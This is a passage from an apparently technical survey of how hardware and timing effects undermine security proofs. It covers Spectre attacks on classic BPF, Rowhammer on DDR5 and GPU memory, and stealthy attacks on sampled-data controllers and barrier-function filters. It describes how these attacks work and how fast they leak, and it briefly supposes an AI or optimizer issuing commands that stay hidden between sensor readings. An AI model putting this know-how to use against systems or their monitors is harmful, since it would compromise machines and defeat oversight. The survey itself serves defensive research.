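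It left classic BPF open, an older and much simpler system that Docker, Chrome and others rely on. Classic BPF runs other people's code in the kernel under very tight restrictions. A filter has two 32-bit registers, can jump only forwards and cannot follow a pointer.

Processor manufacturers had meanwhile added *domain isolation*, which stops predictions learned in a user's program from steering the kernel. *Training Solo* (Wiebing and Giuffrida, 2025) shows that an attacker can bypass even perfect isolation by using the kernel's own branches to train the branch predictor. An unprivileged user installs a classic BPF filter, which the kernel runs. The filter's branches are then kernel branches, so isolation doesn't stop them from influencing other kernel branches.

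Two attacks use this idea. In the first, the filter's branches shape the recent branch history that the processor uses to predict a destination. The second uses a hardware flaw that Intel calls Indirect Target Selection. Some processors could use the destination of a direct branch, which is fixed in the code, as the prediction for an indirect branch elsewhere. The second attack found the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, in a minute on average.

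The filters broke no rule, since they contained only comparisons and forward jumps, which are all that classic BPF offers. The attack depended on where the branches lay in memory and the order in which the processor reached them, and a checker that examines what a filter computes doesn't cover either. Linux places each filter at a random offset, which makes the position harder to control. But a failed attempt did the attacker no harm, so the exploit kept reinstalling the filter until it landed in the right place, which took less than 45 seconds.

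Removing classic BPF would not have been enough to prevent the attack. Wiebing and Giuffrida also searched for branches already in the kernel that could replace the filter, and confirmed one combination that an attacker could exploit on both processor designs with the Intel flaw. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 and Intel's older Coffee Lake were unaffected because they did not speculate past indirect branches in the kernel.

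### Old predictions, new code

In September 2026 the same Amsterdam group, VUSec, published *Branch Target Reuse* with researchers at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Italy. The attack concerns just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a system is running and reuse the memory when they no longer need the code. The kernel has one for BPF. When it replaces one filter with another, the processor makes sure it executes the new code, but the predictor may still hold the old destination.

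If the new filter starts at a slightly different address, the stale prediction sends the processor into the middle of it. Instructions on Intel processors vary in length, so the same bytes decode to different instructions when the processor starts reading from the wrong place. Harmless constants in the filter the kernel approved can then briefly run as instructions that leak a secret.

The attack leaked only 8 bytes a second, but it had little to read because it used the kernel's records to find the right part of memory. Xakep's *Новая разновидность проблемы Spectre v2 угрожает процессорам Intel, AMD и Arm* (2026), a Russian news report, says finding the password hash took about three minutes on Intel's Raptor Cove cores and five on Lion Cove. A second version defeated an optional protection that disguises the constants in filters.

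The complete attacks ran only on Intel processors, but Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that the underlying effect appeared on every Intel, AMD and Arm processor tested. VUSec also tested GraalVM, an Oracle system for running code in several languages. GraalVM's strictest sandbox adjusts every address before use so that it cannot point outside the sandbox. A stale prediction can make the processor jump to the point between the adjustment and the read, skipping the adjustment. In these experiments, GraalVM's activity erased the predictions too soon for an attack, though VUSec doubts that this limit is fundamental.

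Linux now flushes the indirect branch predictors on all cores before it reuses such memory for a classic BPF filter. According to Xakep, the researchers think only hardware changes can remove this whole class of attack.

### A repair in hardware

Hardware repairs have failed too. Domain isolation on recent Intel processors labels each branch prediction with the privilege level at which the processor learned it. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, in *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), found a race in this mechanism. The processor updates its predictor slightly after a branch has run, and if it enters the kernel before then, the update can get the kernel's label. A user's program could thus plant predictions that the processor would treat as the kernel's. The attack worked on up-to-date Linux systems across six generations of Intel processors.

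The table gives the rates at which these attacks read kernel memory, or the host's memory where stated.

| Attack | Intel processor or core | Leaked per second |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training through branch history | Tiger Lake and Lunar Lake | 1.7 KB |
| Self-training through Indirect Target Selection | Comet Lake | 15 KB |
| Self-training through Indirect Target Selection | Rocket Lake | 17 KB |
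| Indirect Target Selection, from a virtual machine to its host | 10th generation | 8.5 KB |
| Branch Privilege Injection | Raptor Cove | 5.6 KiB |
| Branch Target Reuse | Modern Intel processors | 8 bytes |

*SpecIBT* (2026), which develops a formally verified defence, reports that the Linux kernel is still vulnerable to Spectre attacks despite years of work by many developers. It attributes this to coding mistakes, poor compromises between security and speed, and assumptions about attackers that are unclear or too optimistic. Making those assumptions clearer requires stating exactly what a defence should guarantee.

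### Comparing leaks with and without speculation

Noninterference is too strict a test for Spectre vulnerability. With its fence in place and a permitted index, the array function still makes a second read at an address that depends on `a[i]`, so it reveals something about that entry through the cache even on a processor that never speculates. Cheang and colleagues point out that ordinary kernels routinely do this. Such kernels would fail the test whether or not they were vulnerable to Spectre.

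Their solution was to ask only that speculation add no new leak. Take the list $L(x,k)$ from the definition of constant-time code, and let $L^*(x,k)$ be the longer list that also includes whatever the processor does on mispredicted paths. In simplified form, the program is secure if

$$L(x,k) = L(x,k') \ \Rightarrow\ L^*(x,k) = L^*(x,k') \quad \text{for all } x, k, k'$$

With no fence and `i` equal to `N + 2`, the list $L$ contains only the failed test, whatever the secret is. But $L^*$ also contains an address in `b` that depends on the secret, so the function fails the condition. With a fence between the reads, the only extra entry in $L^*$ is the address of `a[i]`, which is the same for every secret, so the function passes. If `i` is a permitted index and two secrets give different values of `a[i]`, their $L$ lists differ, so the condition holds for that pair whatever $L^*$ contains.

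Cheang and colleagues proved this property automatically for a set of small programs. Proving it for a kernel is harder because a kernel is much larger, and because writing down $L^*$ requires knowing which guesses the processor can make. The attacks on classic BPF worked because the defenders' knowledge of these guesses was incomplete. The manufacturer's documentation doesn't always settle which guesses are possible. Intel describes one protection on Lunar Lake as an earlier protection that is now always on, but Wiebing and Giuffrida measured different behaviour. The earlier protection made the predictor ignore branch history in the kernel. On Lunar Lake's faster cores, the predictor began using that history again after 129 kernel branches.

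### Contracts between hardware and software

In *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2021), Marco Guarnieri, Boris Köpf, Jan Reineke and Pepe Vila proposed writing that picture down as a *hardware-software contract*, on which both sides can rely. The contract assigns to each program $p$ and starting state $\sigma$ a list $C(p,\sigma)$ of everything that the processor may reveal. Let $H(p,\sigma)$ be what an attacker can really observe, such as changes in the cache. The processor satisfies the contract if

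$$C(p,\sigma) = C(p,\sigma') \ \Rightarrow\ H(p,\sigma) = H(p,\sigma')$$

for every program and every pair of starting states. The programmer proves separately that $C$ does not depend on the secret. Together the two results imply that $H$ does not depend on it either, and the programmer never needs to know how the predictor works.

Contracts differ in which instructions count and in what each instruction may reveal. The strictest of the main contracts counts only instructions that the program really reaches, and lets them reveal branches and addresses. Ordinary constant-time code is safe on a processor that satisfies this contract. A weaker contract also lets the processor reveal any value that the program really loads. That is enough for a sandboxed program, which never loads a secret if the sandbox works, but not for encryption code, which has to load its key. Guarnieri and colleagues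 showed that some proposed hardware defences meet the weaker contract but not the strict one.

Another contract includes mispredicted paths. It requires less of the hardware and more of the software, because programmers must also check those paths. The eBPF verifier does roughly this when it simulates mispredictions, although its developers had no formal contract from the manufacturers.

### Searching for a processor that breaks its contract

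People outside the manufacturers can't prove that a commercial processor satisfies a contract, because they don't have its design, but they can look for violations. In 2022, Oleksii Oleksenko and colleagues built a tool called Revizor to do this. It generates short random programs and many inputs for each. For every input, it computes the contract's list with a software model, then runs the program on the real processor and records which parts of the cache change. If two inputs have the same list but change different parts of the cache, the processor has leaked information that the contract does not allow it to leak.

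Suppose the contract counts only instructions that the program really reaches, and Revizor runs the array function twice with `i` equal to `N + 2`, first with a secret of 0 and then with a secret of 1. The contract's lists are identical, since both contain only a failed test, but the cache traces differ, so the processor violates the contract. Revizor can find this violation without a description of Spectre. On Intel processors, it rediscovered Spectre and two other known kinds of flaw, along with some previously unreported variants.

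Revizor originally tested one program at a time. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) extends the method to leaks across the security boundaries between programs, the kernel and virtual machines. Its tests on six x86 processors found four new leaks.

A test that finds no violation is weaker evidence of safety than a violation is of a leak. Random programs of a few dozen instructions are unlikely to reproduce the sequence of installation, removal and replacement behind Branch Target Reuse. The tool also detects leaks only through the channels it measures, so a test that records cache contents will miss a leak through clock frequency. An attacker could run the same search to find programs whose effects on the machine differ from the model's predictions.

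### Hidden addresses and free guesses

Speculation can also undermine a proof that an attack is unlikely to succeed. Linux and other systems place the kernel's code and data at random addresses each time they start, so a user who exploits a bug to read or write an address of their choice still has to guess where anything useful is. Davoli, Avanzini and Rezk (2024), in *On Kernel's Safety in the Spectre Era*, proved that if the address space is large enough and there are no side channels and no speculation, an unprivileged attacker has only a very small chance of making the kernel perform an unsafe memory access. Earlier proofs of this kind had excluded code that calculates with addresses or makes indirect jumps, both of which real kernels do.

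The theorem depends on a wrong guess probably hitting an empty address and crashing the system. If a target could be in any of $n$ places, one guess succeeds with probability $1/n$. Speculation lets the attacker guess without causing a crash, by making the processor try an address on a mispredicted path. If the address is empty, the processor discards the error along with everything else on that path. If it holds readable data, a new line appears in the cache. The attacker can try all $n$ places in turn and is then sure to find the target, however well the system chose its random numbers. The BlindSide attack used this sort of probing to defeat Linux's randomisation.

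Davoli and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding a condition called *speculative layout non-interference*. It requires that system calls reveal nothing about where the kernel's contents are in memory, either through their results or through traces in the hardware, including on mispredicted paths. A kernel that meets this condition is safe without randomisation. But the condition is far too strict for practical use. A system call that reads memory leaves traces that depend on where the data is, so the condition would rule out practically every useful call.

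Their third result is more practical. They transform the kernel's code so that the processor cannot perform unsafe reads speculatively, for example by placing a fence before them. If the original kernel was safe without speculation, the transformed one is safe with it. Randomisation cannot provide that initial safety, so the kernel's developers have to establish it another way, such as by proving that each system call accesses only the memory it is entitled to use.

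## Rowhammer and the assumption that memory changes only when written

Rowhammer changes the contents of memory, whereas timing and speculation attacks only read secret data. A program that reads a few memory locations often enough can alter data in neighbouring cells, even if it isn't allowed to read or write that data. Most proofs about software assume this cannot happen.

### How reading one row disturbs another

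Main memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit in a cell, as charge on a capacitor behind one transistor. The cells form grids called banks. The cells in one row, usually a few kilobytes of data, share a control wire. To access any cell, the memory controller has to *activate* its whole row by raising the voltage on that wire, which copies the row's contents into a buffer where reads and writes take place. To use another row of the same bank, it must first close the active row.

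Capacitors leak, so the controller refreshes every row periodically, traditionally once every 64 ms. Between refreshes, each cell's charge has to stay on the right side of a threshold. Each activation of a row causes small voltage fluctuations that speed up leakage in nearby rows. One activation is harmless, but enough of them can drain a neighbouring cell past the threshold before its next refresh. The cell then holds the wrong bit, and the refresh preserves the error because it restores the cell's current value. The capacitor in the first section's toy memory drained in the same way, but here both reads and writes cause the draining. Researchers call the activated row the aggressor and the corrupted row the victim.

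A bank needs about 50 ns between one activation and the next, so the number that fits between two refreshes is

$$\frac{64\ \text{ms}}{50\ \text{ns}} \approx 1.3\ \text{million}$$

Yoongu Kim and colleagues described Rowhammer in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014). They flipped a bit with as few as 139,000 accesses to a neighboring row, which take about 7 ms, a ninth of the usual 64 ms between refreshes. They produced errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, which came from three manufacturers.

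Later chips need far fewer activations. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) gives a 2020 threshold of 4,800 activations per aggressor row for an attack that alternates between the rows on either side of the victim. The comparable figure for the 2013 chips is about 69,000. Some researchers expect the threshold to keep falling with every denser generation, but *From Fleet to Lab* cites measurements of DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, that have stayed between 5,000 and 12,000. Even so, DDR5 allows up to 620,000 activations of a bank between refreshes, so an attacker who needs 5,000 on each side can finish in half a millisecond.

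### One bit in a page table

Operating systems isolate programs from each other with page tables, which the processor uses to convert a program's addresses into physical ones. Each entry holds the number of a physical page. A proof of memory isolation shows, among other things, that the kernel never writes an entry giving a program access to a page it has no right to.

If bit $k$ of the page number flips, the entry points to a page $2^k$ pages away from the original. With 4 KB pages, a flip in bit 9 moves it by 2 MB. The new page may well be useless to the attacker, but if it contains page-table entries, the program can write its own entries and so give itself access to any page in memory. After the first flip, the attack needs only ordinary reads and writes, which the processor permits because the page table permits them.

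seL4 keeps access rights in records called capabilities, which are just as vulnerable to bit flips. Each one names an object and lists what its holder may do with it, so a single flipped bit could change which object it names or add a right.

The proof assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it. A flip like this violates that assumption without refuting the proof, but the theorem then implies nothing about isolation. Verifying the attacker's program would not help, because until the flip, a checker following it instruction by instruction would find only a loop that reads the program's own memory.

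### Tracking the aggressors

Manufacturers responded in DDR4, the generation before DDR5, with *target row refresh*. The memory chip looks for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. But a bank has thousands of rows, and the tracker typically has room for only 4 to 28 of them, according to *Loaded Dice* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The TRRespass attack (2020) overwhelmed the tracker by activating many decoy rows along with the aggressors. Blacksmith (2022) activated the aggressors more often than the decoys, which flipped more bits on more kinds of memory.

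DDR5 resisted Rowhammer for longer. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered its protection and found considerably fewer blind spots, spread over many refresh intervals. An attack therefore has to stay in step with the refreshes for a long time, and Phoenix does this by correcting its timing when it drifts. The group, from ETH Zurich and Google, announced the attack in September 2025. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that it worked against 15 devices from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer, and gave full control of a computer in under two minutes.

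DDR5 chips also contain error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the chip can repair small errors, but the ETH group said that this does not stop Rowhammer (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that target row refresh fails because it has too little randomness, so anyone who works out how it operates can find a pattern that avoids it. ECC fails because its designers did not intend it as a security measure. Google's test machine had SK Hynix memory and an AMD processor, and the company was still investigating other hardware.

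### Graphics memory and error correction

Graphics processors (GPUs) have their own DRAM. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first Rowhammer bit flips in GPU memory, eight of them across four banks of an NVIDIA A6000. There were none on an A100, which uses a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080. The flips could damage machine-learning models by corrupting their weights, but it was not obvious that an attacker could take over a machine with so few.

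*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that Rowhammer attacks on GPU page tables are possible. On these GPUs, 46 bits of a page-table entry hold the page number, so most of the bits are useful targets. NVIDIA's driver puts its first page tables far from user data, which happens to protect them. Once that region is full, however, the driver takes further regions from the same pool as user data. The researchers found an efficient way to fill the first region and a timing signal that revealed when the driver had allocated a new one. They could then place a page table in a row where they already knew a bit would flip.

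The attack gave access to all of the GPU's memory. It extracted secret keys from an encryption library and, by changing a single branch in NVIDIA's mathematics library, reduced the accuracy of image-recognition and other models from as much as 80% to 0%. It also gained full control of the host computer, even though the IOMMU, a component that is supposed to confine a device to the parts of main memory it needs, was switched on. This was possible because the GPU is allowed to write to some of the driver's data, and the driver used that data without checking it.

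GPUBreach required the GPU's error correction to be off, as it was by default at two cloud providers. NVIDIA's main advice was to turn it on. The error-correcting code corrects one wrong bit in each 16-byte word and detects two. If three bits are wrong, it may change the word to another wrong value without raising an error.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) defeated this defence by flipping many more bits. Earlier GPU attacks had activated aggressors and decoys at largely equal rates. Activating the aggressors more often, as Blacksmith does, is harder on a GPU because it tends to merge repeated requests for the same row. *GPUThor* prevented the merging by distributing the requests among groups of threads. The paper also found that the memory applied its Rowhammer protection only about once every 72 refresh intervals, whereas two earlier attacks had assumed that it did so at every interval.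 The table compares these results with those of earlier attacks, including GeForge and GDDRHammer, which also took over the host but only with the IOMMU off.

| Attack | GPU | Bits flipped per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

A simple estimate shows why the numbers matter. If $n$ flips land at random among $N$ words, about $n^2/2N$ pairs of flips share a word. The four banks that the researchers tested on the A5000 contain $2^{24}$ words and produced 94,388 flips, which gives

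$$\frac{94{,}388^2}{2 \times 2^{24}} \approx 266$$

They found 306 words with two flips and two words with three. A hundred times as many flips produces roughly ten thousand times as many words with two flips, so an error-correcting code that was sufficient against GPUHammer's eight flips fails quite suddenly as attacks improve.

The researchers made those counts with error correction off. With it on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. An attacker can do more than crash the GPU, because the program can use the corrupted data during the roughly 10 ms between the detection of a double error and the program being stopped. Lin and colleagues again gained elevated privileges through this delay and through undetected triple errors.

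According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA issued a notice on 21 August 2026, and the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarises the notice. NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but no longer as a complete defence, and a driver update does not fully solve the problem. NVIDIA also advises users to enforce IOMMU isolation, which it says can block or substantially limit the route to the host. GPUBreach took that route with the IOMMU on, so isolation probably limits the route rather than blocking it.

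### Counting every activation

*Per-row activation counting* (PRAC), an optional part of the DDR5 standard, adds an activation counter to each row, so no row goes untracked. When a counter reaches a set limit, the chip alerts the memory controller. The controller then stops all requests on that memory channel for 350 ns, or a small multiple of that, while the chip refreshes the threatened rows and resets the counter.

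The chip must read, increase and rewrite a counter on every activation, whether or not there is an attack. Woo and colleagues report that this extends the time needed to close a row from 16 to 36 ns. In their study, programs ran 14% slower on average with the fastest DDR5 memory considered, but only 2.2% slower at a much lower memory speed. Taneja and Qureshi put the slowdown at about 8.4%. An early Samsung study estimated that the counters and their circuits would enlarge the core of a memory chip by roughly 9%, a large increase in a market where manufacturers compete on price. Google, which helped to define the standard, says that current DDR5 systems do not support it.

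Counting also created a new leak. When one program triggers an alert, every program using the same channel has to wait. Woo and Saileshwar (2025), in *When Mitigations Backfire*, simulated such a system and found that memory accesses took about 545 ns on average during the shortest kind of alert, a delay another program can easily detect. A sender can signal 1 by activating a row up to the limit and 0 by doing nothing. This carried 11 to 41 kilobits per second between programs that shared no data.

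If the two programs have data in the same row, the receiver can learn exactly how many times the sender activated it. For example, if the limit is 500 and the alert comes after the receiver's first activation, the sender must have made 499. Learning the exact count raised the rate to between 39 and 124 kilobits per second. In fewer than 200 encryptions, the same method leaked bits of an AES key from code that looks up secret positions in tables.

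An operator can close many timing channels by turning off the optimisation behind them, but turning off PRAC would leave the memory open to Rowhammer again. Woo and Saileshwar instead have the controller pause at fixed intervals and refresh the neighbours of the most active row during each pause. The pauses come often enough that no counter reaches its limit. Because their timing doesn't depend on what the programs are doing, the delay is independent of the secret, as it is with padding in time protection. The defence slowed the simulated system by 3.4% when 1,024 activations were enough to flip a bit.

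Existing modules will never have these counters, and large operators may reuse those modules for more than a decade. Microsoft has therefore put a defence called Sigries into the memory controller of its Azure Cobalt 200 processor. Sigries normally keeps counts for the most active rows, but when its small tracker overflows, it switches to refreshing the neighbours of randomly chosen rows. Its designers knew that this switch left a brief weakness and limited how often the switch could occur, but they thought switching back to counting was always safe.

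Taneja and Qureshi found that switching between the two modes is unsafe. The argument for each mode assumes that a row enters it with no recent activations, but the other mode does not guarantee this. A row leaving the random mode may already have had hundreds. By their analysis, an attack that rotates among parts of the memory would succeed in about a second, compared with 13 years if the system used random refreshes throughout. The exact times are uncertain because Microsoft has not published the settings it uses and they had to infer them, but the mistake is clear without exact times.

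### A programming language with bit flips

A proof could instead allow for Rowhammer in its model of memory. *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer* (Berger and Naseredini, 2026) does this for a small programming language and checks all its results with the proof assistant Lean.

Ordinarily, writing $v$ to location $x$ turns a memory $m$ into exactly one memory, $m[x \mapsto v]$, which differs from $m$ only at $x$. In the Rowhammer semantics, the write produces a probability distribution over memories. The victim set $V(x)$ contains the locations close enough to $x$ for an access to $x$ to disturb them. The program first performs the intended write, and then the contents of $V(x)$ may change at random. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both hold 0 and an access to $x$ flips $y$ with probability $p$. Writing 1 to $x$ then gives $(x,y) = (1,0)$ with probability $1-p$ and $(1,1)$ with probability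 $p$.

A read of $x$ returns a distribution over pairs of a value and a memory. The value is the one stored at $x$ before the disturbance, so a read can't corrupt its own result, but it can corrupt the results of later reads.

This example from Berger and Naseredini shows the effect on a whole program:

```
x := y;
x := x;
if x = y then skip else P
```

The first line makes `x` equal to `y`, and the second changes nothing, so any ordinary analysis would conclude that the test always succeeds and `P` is dead code. But if `x` and `y` are in adjacent rows, the accesses to `x` can flip a bit of `y` before the test. The two values then differ, and the machine runs `P`. Speculation can also reach dead code, but the processor discards the results of speculation, whereas the results of `P` stay.

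Real memory would need thousands of accesses to flip the bit. The model allows a flip after a single access, with any probability, because a result that holds for memory that flips this easily also holds for memory that is harder to flip.

The best-known software defence is to leave unused guard rows around important data, so that any disturbance falls on rows that hold nothing. One scheme, CATT, puts them between the kernel's memory and that of users. Another, ZebRAM, puts them between all rows of data. Berger and Naseredini prove that sufficient separation restores the ordinary meaning of a program. For a program $P$, every starting memory $m$ and every number of steps $n$,

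$$\pi\big(\text{run}_{\text{RH}}^{\,n}(P,m)\big) = \delta\big(\pi(\text{run}^{\,n}(P,m))\big)$$

The left side is the program's behaviour with Rowhammer and the right side its behaviour without. The function $\pi$ keeps the part of the program still to run, the contents of the protected locations and the list of accesses so far. The symbol $\delta$ means that this outcome has probability 1. The theorem depends on these conditions:

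| Condition | What it requires | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Bits flip only when the program reads or writes | Built into the model |
| Confinement | An access to $x$ disturbs nothing outside $V(x)$ | Measurement of each device |
| No history | A flip depends only on the victim set and the current contents of memory | Simplification |
| No drift | The same probabilities apply throughout the run | Simplification |
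| Separation | If $x$ is protected, $V(x)$ contains no protected location | Measured distances and the true layout of rows |
| Well-formedness | The program uses only protected locations | The program's text |

The dead-branch example violates separation because `x` and `y` are both protected and adjacent. A program that also used an unprotected location next to `x` would violate well-formedness. The theorem allows flips within a victim set to have any probability and to depend on one another.

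The condition on history is false for real DRAM, where a cell flips because of thousands of earlier activations. Berger and Naseredini expect the result to hold in a more realistic model. That seems plausible, because the proof relies only on flips staying inside the victim set. A more practical limit is that the model contains only one program. On a shared machine, the rows that other programs can access must also be far enough away.

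The theorem extends to confidentiality, which Rowhammer threatens because whether a bit flips can depend on the data around it. An attack called RAMBleed used this dependence to read memory. With the same separation, a program has noninterference under Rowhammer if and only if it has noninterference without Rowhammer. Like the condition that Cheang and colleagues set for speculation, this rules out only new leaks, so a program that copies a secret into a public variable is still insecure.

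Confinement and separation depend on the particular chip and are hard to establish. Manufacturers do not publish how they arrange the rows, and the chip may remap addresses internally, so neighbouring addresses may not be physically adjacent. Disturbance can also reach further than researchers first thought. An attack called Half-Double flipped bits beyond a row's immediate neighbours. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the assumption of purely local disturbance fails on some devices.

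Even a careful measurement of the flip threshold can go out of date. In *DiscoRD*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) measured the thresholds of 317,985 rows in 212 DDR4 chips, testing each row 1,000 times. The lowest threshold in a chip changed by at least 21% over time, and the weakest row in one measurement could rank 213th in another. In some chips, up to 12 rows flipped at counts that would have seemed safe after a single round of testing. Berger and Naseredini's theorem does not use the threshold, but a measured victim set can probably go out of date too, because a distance at which nothing flipped during the test may not be safe later.

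## Control loops between samples and at resonance

A Rowhammer attack corrupts a memory row between refreshes. A computer that controls a machine has a similar blind spot between measurements. It reads its sensors, calculates a command, sends it to a motor or valve, and holds that command until the next one is due, while the machine keeps moving.

Engineers often prove such a *sampled-data system* safe by replacing its continuous motion with a list of states, one per measurement, and showing that every listed state is safe. The list leaves out everything that happens between measurements, just as the mapping in a refinement proof leaves out some details.

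### A mass that strays and returns

Suppose a computer moves a mass along a straight track by sending an acceleration command every second. The mass accelerates at exactly the commanded rate until the next command arrives. A sensor measures its position and velocity every three seconds. Adding $a$, $-2a$ and $a$ to the three commands between two measurements moves the mass off its intended course by the amounts shown in the table.

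| Time (s) | Change in velocity (m/s) | Change in position (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $a$ | $0.5a$ |
| 1.5 | 0 | $0.75a$ |
| 2 | $-a$ | $0.5a$ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ is 4 m/s², the mass strays 3 m off course but is back on course at the right speed by the next sensor reading. A model with one state per measurement predicts the same safe readings with or without the extra commands. A model with one state per command shows a deviation, but only of 2 m, because the peak comes halfway through the second command.

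The trick works because there are three commands and only two quantities to restore. For added commands $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the velocity and position return to normal if

$$a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 2.5a_1 + 1.5a_2 + 0.5a_3 = 0$$

Every solution is a multiple of $(1, -2, 1)$. If the sensor took a reading every two seconds, there would be two equations for two commands, and the only solution would be to add nothing. An ordinary controller has no reason to send this pattern, but an optimizer might if its score depended on what happens between readings.

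### Attacks that leave every reading unchanged

*A Zero-stealthy Attack for Sampled-data Control Systems via Input Redundancy* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018) shows when such an attack is possible on a linear system. The attacker can add to the commands sent to the machine but can't tamper with the sensor readings. The attack is *zero-stealthy* if every reading is exactly what it would have been without the attack. An alarm that compares the controller's commands with the readings therefore can't detect it.

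Suppose the machine has $p$ inputs, each updated every $T_a$ seconds, and $q$ outputs, each measured every $T_s$ seconds. The attacker has commands to spare if

$$\frac{p}{T_a} > \frac{q}{T_s}$$

that is, if the machine receives more command values per second than the sensors return readings. This can happen because the commands are more frequent or because there are more inputs than outputs. There are two further conditions. The spare commands must be able to disturb the machine, and the attacker must be able to hide from the sensors whatever disturbance remains from earlier rounds.

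The sensor in the mass example measures the whole state, so each excursion starts again from zero. Real sensors usually measure only part of the state, so the unmeasured part can be wrong even at the moment of measurement, and the error can grow from one round to the next. In theory, the attacker can make this error as large as they like and make it grow as fast as they like.

Kim and colleagues simulated an attack on the X-38, a prototype spacecraft for bringing crews back to Earth. Its controller updated three inputs every 0.04 seconds and read nine outputs every 0.16 seconds, so the attacker chose 12 command values for every nine readings. The simulated vehicle moved further and further from its proper state while the readings stayed normal. In the repeating part of the attack, the four commands to each input had almost exactly the proportions 1, −3, 3, −1. This is a longer version of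 the pattern that moved the mass.

Faster sensors don't necessarily prevent the attack. It also worked in a simulation where the sensor took readings every 0.4 seconds and the commands changed only once a second. The machine had three inputs and one output, so the attacker had six command values for every five readings.

The attacker needs an exact model of the machine and its timing, but can calculate the whole sequence in advance without live data. When Kim and colleagues made the attacker's estimate of the timing ratio wrong by 0.1%, the readings gradually departed from normal, although perhaps too late to prevent damage. The results come from simulations of linear models with no limit on the size of a command, but real motors have limits. To move the mass by 3 m, for example, the middle command has to change by 8 m/s², and a motor that could manage only half of that would move it by 1.5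 m.

Kim and colleagues suggest three defences: removing inputs the machine doesn't need, keeping the model secret, and taking extra readings at irregular times. Secrecy would probably do little against an AI that calculates the commands itself, because the AI needs a good model to do its job. Irregular readings look more promising, because a single reading halfway through the mass's excursion would show it 3 m out of place.

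### Barrier functions

Irregular readings can detect an excursion, but a *control barrier function* is meant to prevent one. This is a function $h$ of the system's state that is zero or negative when the state is safe and positive when it is not. A filter between the planner and the motors accepts a command only if

$$\dot h \le \alpha(-h)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. So the closer the system is to the boundary of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach. If the planner's command fails the test, the filter usually substitutes the nearest command that passes. The filter is thus a verified constraint that a computer applies at every step.

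The guarantee assumes that the filter acts continuously. Suppose a robot's speed towards a wall, in metres per second, may be at most twice its distance from the wall in metres. At 1 m, it may travel at 2 m/s. If it slows continuously as the distance shrinks, it never reaches the wall. But if it holds 2 m/s for a full second between measurements, it hits the wall after half a second, even though it obeyed the rule when its distance was last measured.

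Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, extend the guarantee to the time between samples by subtracting a margin:

$$\dot h \le \alpha(-h) - \nu(T)$$

$T$ is the sampling period, and $\nu(T)$ allows for any change that could occur before the next sample. One choice is $\nu = lT\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the state's maximum rate of change and $l$ measures how sharply the terms of the condition vary with the state.

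Their best method limits how quickly $h$ can accelerate. Let $M$ be an upper limit on its second derivative, and let $\gamma$ be a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the remaining distance to the boundary the system may use up in one period. The filter requires

$$\dot h \le -\frac{\gamma}{T}h - \frac{1}{2}TM$$

at each sample. At a time $\tau$ after the sample, the value of $h$ is then at most

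$$h + \dot h\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}M\tau^2 \ \le\ \left(1 - \frac{\gamma\tau}{T}\right)h - \tfrac{1}{2}M\tau(T-\tau)$$

where $h$ and $\dot h$ on both sides are the values at the sample. If the system was safe then, $h$ was not positive, so neither term on the right is positive at any time up to $T$. The system therefore stays safe until the next sample, when the argument starts again.

### What the margin costs

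The margin makes the filter stricter, so the system may have to stay out of a strip just inside the boundary that is in fact safe. With the second-derivative method, the width of this strip, measured in units of $h$, is at most

$$\frac{T^2M}{2\gamma}$$

Halving the sampling period cuts the width of this strip to a quarter, but with the margin $lT\Delta$ it would only halve the width. Breeden and colleagues calculated the narrowest strip each method could achieve for a simulated wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle of radius 10.

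| Method | $T$ = 0.1 | $T$ = 0.01 | $T$ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier bound, exponential in $T$ | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Margin $lT\Delta$ | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Second-derivative bound | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

At a period of 0.1, the exponential bound gives a strip far larger than any real obstacle course. Under that bound or the $lT\Delta$ margin, the robot turned away from its target. Breeden and colleagues then added a corridor 0.3 units wide. The robot got through with the second-derivative bound but stopped with the best of the other methods. A robot that stops or turns away can still satisfy a safety proof, so an operator who needs the job done will be tempted to reduce the margin.

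Sometimes the stricter filter leaves no permitted command. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) describes a simulated robot that had to go round an obstacle and reach a target within five seconds, updating its commands every 0.1 seconds. With an ordinary barrier function, the robot crossed the obstacle's edge when it started out heading straight at the obstacle or 15 degrees to one side. With a margin added, it never crossed the edge, but at all four starting angles tested, it reached a point where no command met every requirement.

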